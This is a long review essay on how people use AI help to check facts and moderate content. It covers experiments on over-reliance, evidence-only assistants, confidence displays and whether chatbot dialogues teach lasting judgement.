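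The second experiment tested the remedy by giving 51 workers a version with fixed estimates and 58 a version with movable sliders. Both groups bet up to 20 points on each answer. Workers with movable sliders won about 1.7 points more per claim, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). They did better on the three claims where the software was less accurate, but some did worse on the two it got right.

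It isn't clear that the sliders themselves helped. People who moved them scored no better than people in the same group who left them alone, and use fell from 79% on the first claim to roughly 45% on the last three. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that trying the sliders once may have taught people to question the software. This is possible, but they go too far in the abstract when they say that people could often improve their performance by interacting with wrong predictions. The experiments are stronger evidence that wrong predictions are harmful than that sliders reduce the harm.

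### What people know, what they catch and who should decide

The case for assistance assumes that people know or can find out things that the model can't, that they notice its mistakes, and that the decision should be theirs.

There is good evidence for the first assumption, at least for some cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The researchers recruited 475 people through Prolific, an online service, without selecting for fact-checking ability. The AI searched the web and matched the reference label for 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people matched it 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five people matched it 80.6% of the time.

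The AI rated each sentence 50 times, and the team measured its confidence by how much the usable ratings agreed. The people were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

Whether people notice an AI's mistakes depends a lot on who they are. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 27 journalists with 406 online workers. Each participant rated eight news items, then saw a simulated AI's rating and could reconsider. The researchers deliberately made two of the eight AI ratings wrong, both on clearly true or clearly false items so that the errors would be easier to spot.

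| | Alone | With the AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 75% | – |
| Online workers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The journalists followed the wrong ratings much less often than the online workers did, but they gained almost nothing from the right ones, while the online workers gained nine points. This complicates the design of assistive tools, because the people who most need help are the least able to tell when it is bad. Written explanations brought the online workers close to the journalists' accuracy, but people wrote those explanations, and Schmitt and colleagues describe them as an idealised version of what a future system might produce. Only ten journalists saw the explanations.

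The third assumption is about rights, so an accuracy score can't settle it. It is stronger for readers, who have to decide for themselves what to believe, than for moderators, who rule on other people's posts. A user whose post is removed cares whether the ruling was correct and whether anyone can explain it, and has no particular interest in the moderator's independence.

Control can cause harm even when it is given to readers. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a user could lower the reputation of every publisher they dislike until the tool's output matched their views, and that rival groups could share their own "corrections". They also hope that two people who disagree might use the tool together to find out which sources they disagree about. Their experiments did not test for these harms or for this benefit.

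### What the person sees, and when

Designers of these tools can show evidence without a verdict, replace "true" or "false" with a percentage, state the model's confidence, ask people for their own answer before showing the model's, or send people only the uncertain cases. Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Just Warnings*, tested percentages on 537 Americans recruited through Prolific. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments, some of which displayed the AI's confidence. The timing in the first row below comes from Si and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia passages, and the remaining figures come from Jain and colleagues and Schmitt and colleagues.

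| Design | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict | 91.3% for people and AI combined, against 89.3% without the evidence | No harm found where the AI was wrong | 2.5 minutes per claim, against 1 minute with an explanation |
| A percentage instead of "true" or "false" | No clear difference in how far opinions moved | Unknown, because the assistant was always right | Not compared |
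| Stated confidence | No significant effect across experiments | Occurred when shown with a verdict and explanation | Not compared |
| Own answer first, then advice | Online workers gained 9 points, journalists 1 | Online workers followed wrong ratings more than journalists did | Not compared |
| Only uncertain cases go to people | 89.3%, against 87.7% for the AI alone | None, because people saw no advice | About 85% fewer human ratings |

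Assistants work best when they show evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested ten versions of an assistant on the low-confidence sentences, varying whether people saw search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. People over-relied on the AI because of the verdicts and confidence. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

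The two-point gain looks small because people rated only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. If people rated the same 280 sentences in both set-ups, an overall score of 91.3% implies that those with the evidence got about 85% right, compared with 71% in the first round without it. Some of that difference could come from using different raters in a later round. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the assistants that gave more direct guidance made them less accurate.

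People like percentages, but there is less evidence that percentages improve their judgement. Tang and colleagues had each participant rate one health post from −10 to +10, see an assistant's assessment, and rate the post again. Some saw the word "true" or "false", and others saw a pie chart with a probability. People found the pie chart more informative and were more willing to use such a system. Ratings changed by a similar amount in both groups, though the study couldn't rule out a modest difference.

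The percentages were also random. For a true post, the software picked any number from 60 to 95, and larger numbers influenced people slightly more. The size of the number made no detectable difference for false posts. The experiment therefore tested how people react to a percentage, but couldn't show whether an accurate one helps. A percentage is only useful if posts marked 95% are true more often than posts marked 60%.

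A related way to express doubt is to show the model's two most likely answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Seeing two answers mostly helped people recognise a correct suggestion and did little to protect them from a wrong one. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on the 76 it had got wrong.

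Asking people for their own answer first is meant to make them think before they see advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. But Schmitt and colleagues and Tang and colleagues had everyone answer first, so neither study can show what effect the order had. The online workers' results do show that bad advice can still mislead people who have already formed an opinion.

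Sending people only the uncertain cases saves the most work. At the pace of the first round, rating all 1,918 sentences five or six times each would take about 420 hours of human work, while rating only the 280 uncertain ones would take about 60. The combined human and AI result is still better than the AI's alone. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) proposed a similar division of labour for content moderation, in which AI takes over part of a large volume of decisions.

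### Assisted moderation and reporting

Someone checking a factual claim can search the web, but a moderator deciding whether a post is hateful may have no page to look up. The useful evidence is often in the post itself, and the difficulty is noticing it.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, trained a language model to point out what an earlier judgement had missed. Many annotators had labelled conversations between people and a chatbot as toxic or not. The earlier judgement came from one group of them, Asian millennial women with a college degree or higher, and the reference label was the majority view of all annotators. Training rewarded the model for finding features that, when added to the group's judgement, improved predictions of the reference label. These features included "promotes or condones violence" and "offers safe alternative".

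The team then recruited 232 Americans through Prolific, without requiring moderation experience. Each participant judged whether the chatbot's last reply was toxic in 28 conversations, seven for each kind of help. Participants always saw the first group's judgement.

| Additional help | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Features from a method that ignored the earlier judgement | 48.0% |
| A direct "toxic" or "not toxic" prediction | 48.2% |
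| Features that the earlier judgement had missed, with an excerpt and explanation | 60.9% |

An 11-point gain is large, and the experiment supports showing moderators specific evidence instead of another verdict. But nearly 61% is a poor score on a yes-or-no question. The judgement that everyone saw matched the reference label 84.7% of the time across the whole dataset, so people who copied it should have done far better, unless the test contained unusually many of the first group's mistakes. Participants seem to have given good information too little weight (under-reliance). On these figures, the new features were much more useful to software than to people, since a statistical model that combined them with the same judgement reached 87.8% on the dataset.

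In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier stage of moderation, when a user reports a post. Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a report of illegal content to explain why the content is illegal. Few users know whether an offensive post counts as incitement, hate speech or neither under German criminal law.

The team recruited 489 Prolific users in Germany, again without seeking professionals, and randomly assigned them to three versions of a reporting form. Exclusions left 450 people, 150 for each version. The first version offered no AI help, and the second recommended one legal category with a short reason. The third gave arguments for and against several categories without preselecting any, similar to the contrastive explanations that Si and colleagues had tested on factual claims. Each person saw ten harmless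 posts and two illegal ones. In the groups with AI help, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right category when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right category when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, its balanced arguments still supported the wrong category more strongly and played down the others, but most people chose correctly anyway. The arguments helped most when the wrong category was legally close to the right one, which was also the kind of mistake that misled people most.

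Which form is better depends on how often the AI is right. The lower accuracy with correct advice could be chance. If it is real, the balanced form produces more correct reports until the AI is right about 86% of the time, and above that the single recommendation does better:

28.0 × (1 − a) = 4.7 × a, so a ≈ 0.86

The calculation counts every mistake equally and ignores the extra half-minute. It also assumes that people's responses wouldn't change as the AI improved.

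Choosing the right legal category didn't make the reports better in every other way. Two trained raters found no reliable difference in the quality of the reasons people wrote, whether the writers had balanced arguments, one recommendation or no help. According to the paper's abstract, a single recommendation can make these reasons worse, but the main comparison doesn't show that.

People given balanced arguments were no more restrained, either. When the AI wrongly favoured an overly broad category, 91.7% of them chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those given one recommendation. This difference could also be due to chance. The study provides little evidence about false reports, because the team excluded people who reported the harmless posts.

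### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared human-AI teams with the person or the AI, whichever did better alone, because a team can outperform the person and still do worse than the AI. They collected 370 results from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews.

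They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. A value of 0.5 means the team's average score was half a standard deviation higher.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
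| – where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |
| – when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| – when creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In one of the experiments, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, while people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Both tasks used the same interface and source of participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI.

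Moderation and fact-checking usually involve choosing among fixed options, so the averages are discouraging for assistance there. But the results varied enormously between experiments, nearly all of which predate today's language models. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and then a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The evidence is therefore mostly about AI advice, with little on other ways of dividing the work.

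Later studies have had mixed results. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI that broke the task into visible steps and supplied supporting documents. The tool did much of what Nguyen and colleagues had asked for, but people using it were right 66% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone (70%).

The online workers in the study by Schmitt and colleagues did better than the AI, but they started out almost as accurate as it was, and its mistakes were easy ones.

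*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is a more surprising exception. People alone answered just over a third of its questions correctly, but teams of people and AI got 81.7% right, compared with about three quarters for the best AI on each team. The people could choose between two AI answers, and only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both. Disagreement between two AIs may be a useful warning that one is wrong, which a single chatbot can't provide. But the task was answering questions, so the result may not carry over to judging whether a post is hateful.

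### The cost of adding a person

The strongest objection to assistive tools is that giving a person the final say can add mistakes once the model is more accurate than they are. If the four-point loss in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* held for 10,000 claims, keeping a person in charge would mean 400 more wrong verdicts. Readers or users would suffer from those mistakes so that someone else could keep control of decisions they were making badly. This problem also becomes harder to avoid as models improve.

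The objection depends on who the person is. Most of these experiments used online workers with no special training, while the journalists beat the simulated AI by 13 points without help, so professionals could still improve on some models. Their advantage over a current model is probably smaller, though. The simulated AI was designed to be right only three quarters of the time, and the search-equipped chatbots that He and colleagues tested in 2026 judged roughly 80% to 91% of headlines correctly. These scores aren't directly comparable because the items differed.

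One reply is that somebody has to be accountable. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, as EU law does for complaints about moderation. In those cases, people with AI help should be compared with people working alone, and they do substantially better. Accountability is a good reason to keep a person in some decisions despite a loss of accuracy, but not to show that person the AI's verdict before they decide. A reviewer who sees only the evidence can explain the decision just as well and is less likely to copy the AI's mistakes.

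Another reply is that people are needed for unusual cases, and the results on the 280 uncertain sentences support this. People were nearly 11 points more accurate than the AI on those sentences, and handing them over raised the accuracy of the whole system. But people can lose this advantage if they see the model's output. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw it on low-confidence questions adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not. A platform that sends people the cases its model has low confidence in shouldn't also show them the model's guess.

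Sorting by confidence also misses unusual cases that the AI classifies with high confidence. The accuracy figures that Jain and colleagues report imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes. Roughly 111 were among the uncertain sentences that went to people. The other 125, more than half, were among the sentences where the AI was confident, so no person checked them.

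## Whether help from a model teaches people to judge

A person can catch a model's confident mistakes only if they can judge claims without its help. In 2018, Nguyen and colleagues hoped that using their software might train people to do this. Several research teams have since tested whether using chatbots does.

### One reader, three outcomes

Suppose a study participant, Maya, believes a caption saying a photograph shows a flood in her city. A chatbot finds the original, taken in another country eight years ago, and she changes her mind. She then judges other captions with the chatbot's help, and a month later she judges new ones alone.

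| Outcome | Before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the flood caption, out of 100 | 80 | 15 |
| Correct on ten captions, first alone and then with the chatbot | 6 | 9 |
| Correct on ten new captions, alone | 6 | 5 |

Maya's belief about one photograph has stayed corrected, and she judges pictures better when the chatbot is there. But the chatbot looked up every picture, so she never practised doing it herself. She has also got used to being warned about fakes, so when no warning comes she assumes a picture is real. Researchers who measured only the lasting correction and her performance with the chatbot would conclude that it had helped her.

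### A month of persuasive dialogues

The MIT Media Lab ran the best-known test of the third outcome. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 67 American and British adults who completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants first judged four headlines with images, two real and two fabricated, on their own. They then discussed each item with GPT-4o for up to nine exchanges and judged it again. GPT-4o could search the web and had instructions to persuade participants who were wrong and reinforce those who were right. Finally, participants judged four new items on their own.

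| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same items, after the dialogue against before it | +21.3 points |
| New items, alone, straight after using the AI: week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 points |
| New items, alone, at the start of a session: week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 points (could be chance) |

The paper's abstract gives the first two figures as percentages, but they are percentage points. A fall of 15.3 percentage points from 70% to 54.7%, for example, would be a relative decline of about 22%.

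The gain with help is large because people mostly accepted what the model told them. They changed their answer in 81% of conversations when it was wrong at the start, and kept it in 99% when it was right. Together with the 21.3-point gain, these rates imply that accuracy rose from roughly 73% to 94%. The researchers had also removed the six items that the system misjudged, so its advice to participants was almost always right.

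The decline is harder to interpret, because no group took the same tests without AI. The team spread only 49 items over the three sessions, and its analysis adjusts for differences between people but not between items. Accuracy on fabricated items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real ones barely changed. This could have happened because the last session included a few unusually convincing fakes, or because participants had learned to rely on the chatbot to spot fakes.

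Rani and colleagues raise fatigue as another possible explanation. The final test came at the end of a 40-minute session, and by the third session people may have been bored as well as tired. Dropout is a weaker explanation because the analysis follows the same 67 people throughout. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 left early and the team excluded 10 for failing attention checks. Those who left might have responded differently to the AI, though.

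The third row of the table matters most for lasting skill, because it shows how people did after two weeks away from the chatbot. The plausible range is from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 2, so the study is decent evidence that the dialogues didn't teach people much and weak evidence that they did lasting harm.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory had a similar result. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) reported that 80 participants' accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% after they talked to the AI, then fell to about 60% on new items without it. The experiment took place in one session, so the help had no measurable benefit even minutes later.

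Participants' own impressions are a poor guide to whether they have learned to judge. In the month-long study, 18 of the 67 participants began sceptical and came to trust the AI, and some of them said it had taught them to spot fakes. Unaided accuracy had not improved across the whole group, although the paper doesn't report separate scores for those 18.

### Why a corrected belief can last

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that such dialogues work even when people think they are talking to a human, so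 deference to a machine is probably not the main reason they work.

This is compatible with the MIT results. Someone who learns why a particular theory is wrong can remember the reason for months, as Maya remembers where the flood photograph came from. The dialogues were designed to change a belief, not to teach people how to check the next claim.

Costello and colleagues report that people also became less likely to believe unrelated conspiracy theories. This looks more like a general skill, but people who had only grown more doubtful of all such theories would show the same drop without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

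### Questions instead of answers

If people learn little when a model gives them the answer, perhaps the model should ask them questions instead. Given the statement "My nephew got ill after the vaccine, so the vaccine made him ill," an ordinary assistant would explain that one event following another doesn't prove that the first caused the second. A questioning assistant would ask, "If someone falls ill after a vaccine, does it follow that the vaccine was the cause?" and leave the user to answer.

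Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this idea on 204 people judging whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Those who got questions recognised flawed statements better than those who got no feedback and those who got explanations from a system that was always correct. The result is promising for judgement with help, but it leaves open whether people would ask themselves the same questions once the assistant was gone.

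The month-long MIT study offers a hint that guided questions from a chatbot might teach people to judge. When the chatbot asked them, people tended to do slightly worse on fabricated items during the dialogue and better on new ones afterwards. But these correlations come from a search through 21 conversational strategies, and the one for later performance only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.047). Guided questions also went with higher accuracy before the dialogue, so people who already judged well may have given replies that led the model to ask more questions.

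In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants judged real photographs, some with false captions. One group got no correction, a second got links to sources, a third got a written explanation and a fourth talked to a chatbot. The chatbot asked whether the caption fitted the picture and the evidence, who had published it and what the surrounding evidence showed. It gave a verdict only at the end.

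The chatbot produced the largest immediate gain in discernment, but it was only about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. When 2,142 participants judged claims without help a week later, none of the three kinds of correction showed a detectable advantage.

Jaidka and colleagues go further and argue that the chatbot group fell behind, with people in India becoming worse even at judging claims they had never discussed. The pooled figures suggest a less negative result. Relative to the group without corrections, chatbot users lost 0.10 points over the week (p = 0.09). Subtracting that loss from their initial gain leaves them about 0.03 points below the others, which is practically level. The decline in India was clear in one analysis, but a separate test in the United States pointed weakly in the opposite direction.

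People may also have learned little because they took little part in the dialogue. Jaidka and colleagues logged 12,912 messages in 3,823 conversations, an average of fewer than 3.5 per conversation, although the dialogue had five steps. Some participants complained of slow or repetitive replies. A quicker chatbot that people used for weeks might do better, but a single question-based conversation apparently isn't enough.

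Trials in other subjects are more encouraging. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, found that high-school students who used an ordinary chatbot for maths practice later scored lower on their own than those who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared guided AI, unrestricted AI and no AI in an undergraduate statistics course. Guided students did no better during practice, but on the fourth quiz without help they scored 23 points more than students who had no AI. That estimate is very uncertain (5 to 39 points), the analysis was exploratory, and the guided students' lead on the final exam could be due to chance.

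*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with the mistake a person is likely to make. People who read them became better at deciding for themselves than people who read ordinary one-sided ones. None of these tasks was fact-checking, though. A statistics quiz tests methods the course has just taught, whereas a reader who sees a new rumour must first work out how to check it.

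### Checks that a user can't copy

Accurate help may teach so little because people have no need to check it. Trattner (2026) models this idea mathematically in *Verification Learning Theory*. Suppose a study finds that a sports drink helps trained athletes, and an advert says it helps everyone. An assistant correctly replies that the evidence is insufficient. A user who is asked only for a verdict can copy that reply without reading the study.

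But suppose the tool prompts the user to say which change to the study would alter the verdict, such as running it for ten weeks instead of eight, or running it on people who don't exercise. The assistant's verdict doesn't contain the answer, so the user has to notice that the study tested the wrong people. Checking who was tested also works for claims about medicines or reading apps.

Trattner also predicts that people learn less from an assistant they believe is always right, because they check it less. In the model, a person's estimate of its reliability is:

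estimated reliability = (κ·ρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability the person was told to expect, κ is the number of observed verdicts that statement counts for, and m is the number of correct verdicts among the n seen so far. If people are told that a tool is right 80% of the time, and this warning counts for ten verdicts, then after thirty correct verdicts in a row their estimate is (10 × 0.8 + 30) / 40 = 95%, and the warning has lost most of its effect. Giving people wrong answers to keep them alert would be a terrible way to run a fact-checking service, so questions that make them check seem the better option.

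For now the theory rests on simulations and earlier research. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) summarises the closest trial, which counts slightly against designs that only make people answer first. The trial randomly assigned 552 American adults to see an AI's verdict straight away, to see evidence and commit to a judgement before the verdict, or to practise with sources. After ten health claims and a median gap of eight days, 474 of them judged sixteen new claims using evidence cards but no AI.

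Participants who committed to a judgement before seeing the verdict did not do detectably better than those who saw it straight away. Their odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times as high, which would mean about 65% correct against 70%, although the difference could be chance. The trial had no group without practice, so it can't show whether anyone learned anything.

### Leaving the page

Lateral reading, or leaving a page to look up its source, is a more specific skill to teach. Someone who finds the Ebola story on a site that looks like a local newspaper would open a new tab and search for the site's name, because the page itself mostly shows how well it was designed. If the hospital, the health department and the established local papers have reported no outbreak, and nobody seems to have heard of the site before last month, the reader can stop checking.

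Jaidka and colleagues review research showing that teaching this procedure improves how people evaluate sources. But gains in media literacy tend to fade without reinforcement, and an hour-long, in-person training in India produced no measurable improvement in identifying misinformation. Trattner, however, cites school lessons and a podcast that taught people to judge claims about medical treatments and still helped them a year later. People can evidently keep this kind of skill, at least when the rules are clear and the subject is narrow.

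A chatbot that reports a site's reputation does the lateral reading for the user, which is useful but gives the user no practice. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the chatbot instead demonstrate the whole procedure once. Then, over several claims on different days, it would leave out more of the steps each time and ask the user to supply them. They haven't tested this design.

The tool would also have to teach the procedure accurately. One MIT participant concluded that a story found on only one site is most likely false. That rule would catch many hoaxes, but a genuine scoop also starts on one site, and a propaganda network can put a false story on dozens. Users have to learn to check whether the sites carrying a story are independent of one another.

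### What an educational tool would have to show

A tool meant to teach judgement should make people better at assessing new claims, both true and false, without AI help and some time after they last used the tool. If it teaches lateral reading, people need web access when they are tested, because nobody can show that skill with only a headline and a picture.

Whether a tool seems to teach people can depend on the comparison group. In an invented example from Trattner, people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. Practising with the tool taught them something, but no more than ordinary practice would have. Trattner uses the term "verification on loan" for cases where people are more accurate while they have the tool but, once it is removed, do no better than people who practised without it.

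The trial would also need about 1,700 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an advantage as small as the one Jaidka and colleagues' chatbot had on the first day. Their retest had roughly 535. A smaller trial could detect a larger effect, and a tool that takes up hours of a student's time ought to produce one.

A fact-checking tool, like a calculator, can be useful without teaching people anything. But its makers shouldn't cite how accurate people are while using it as evidence that it teaches them.
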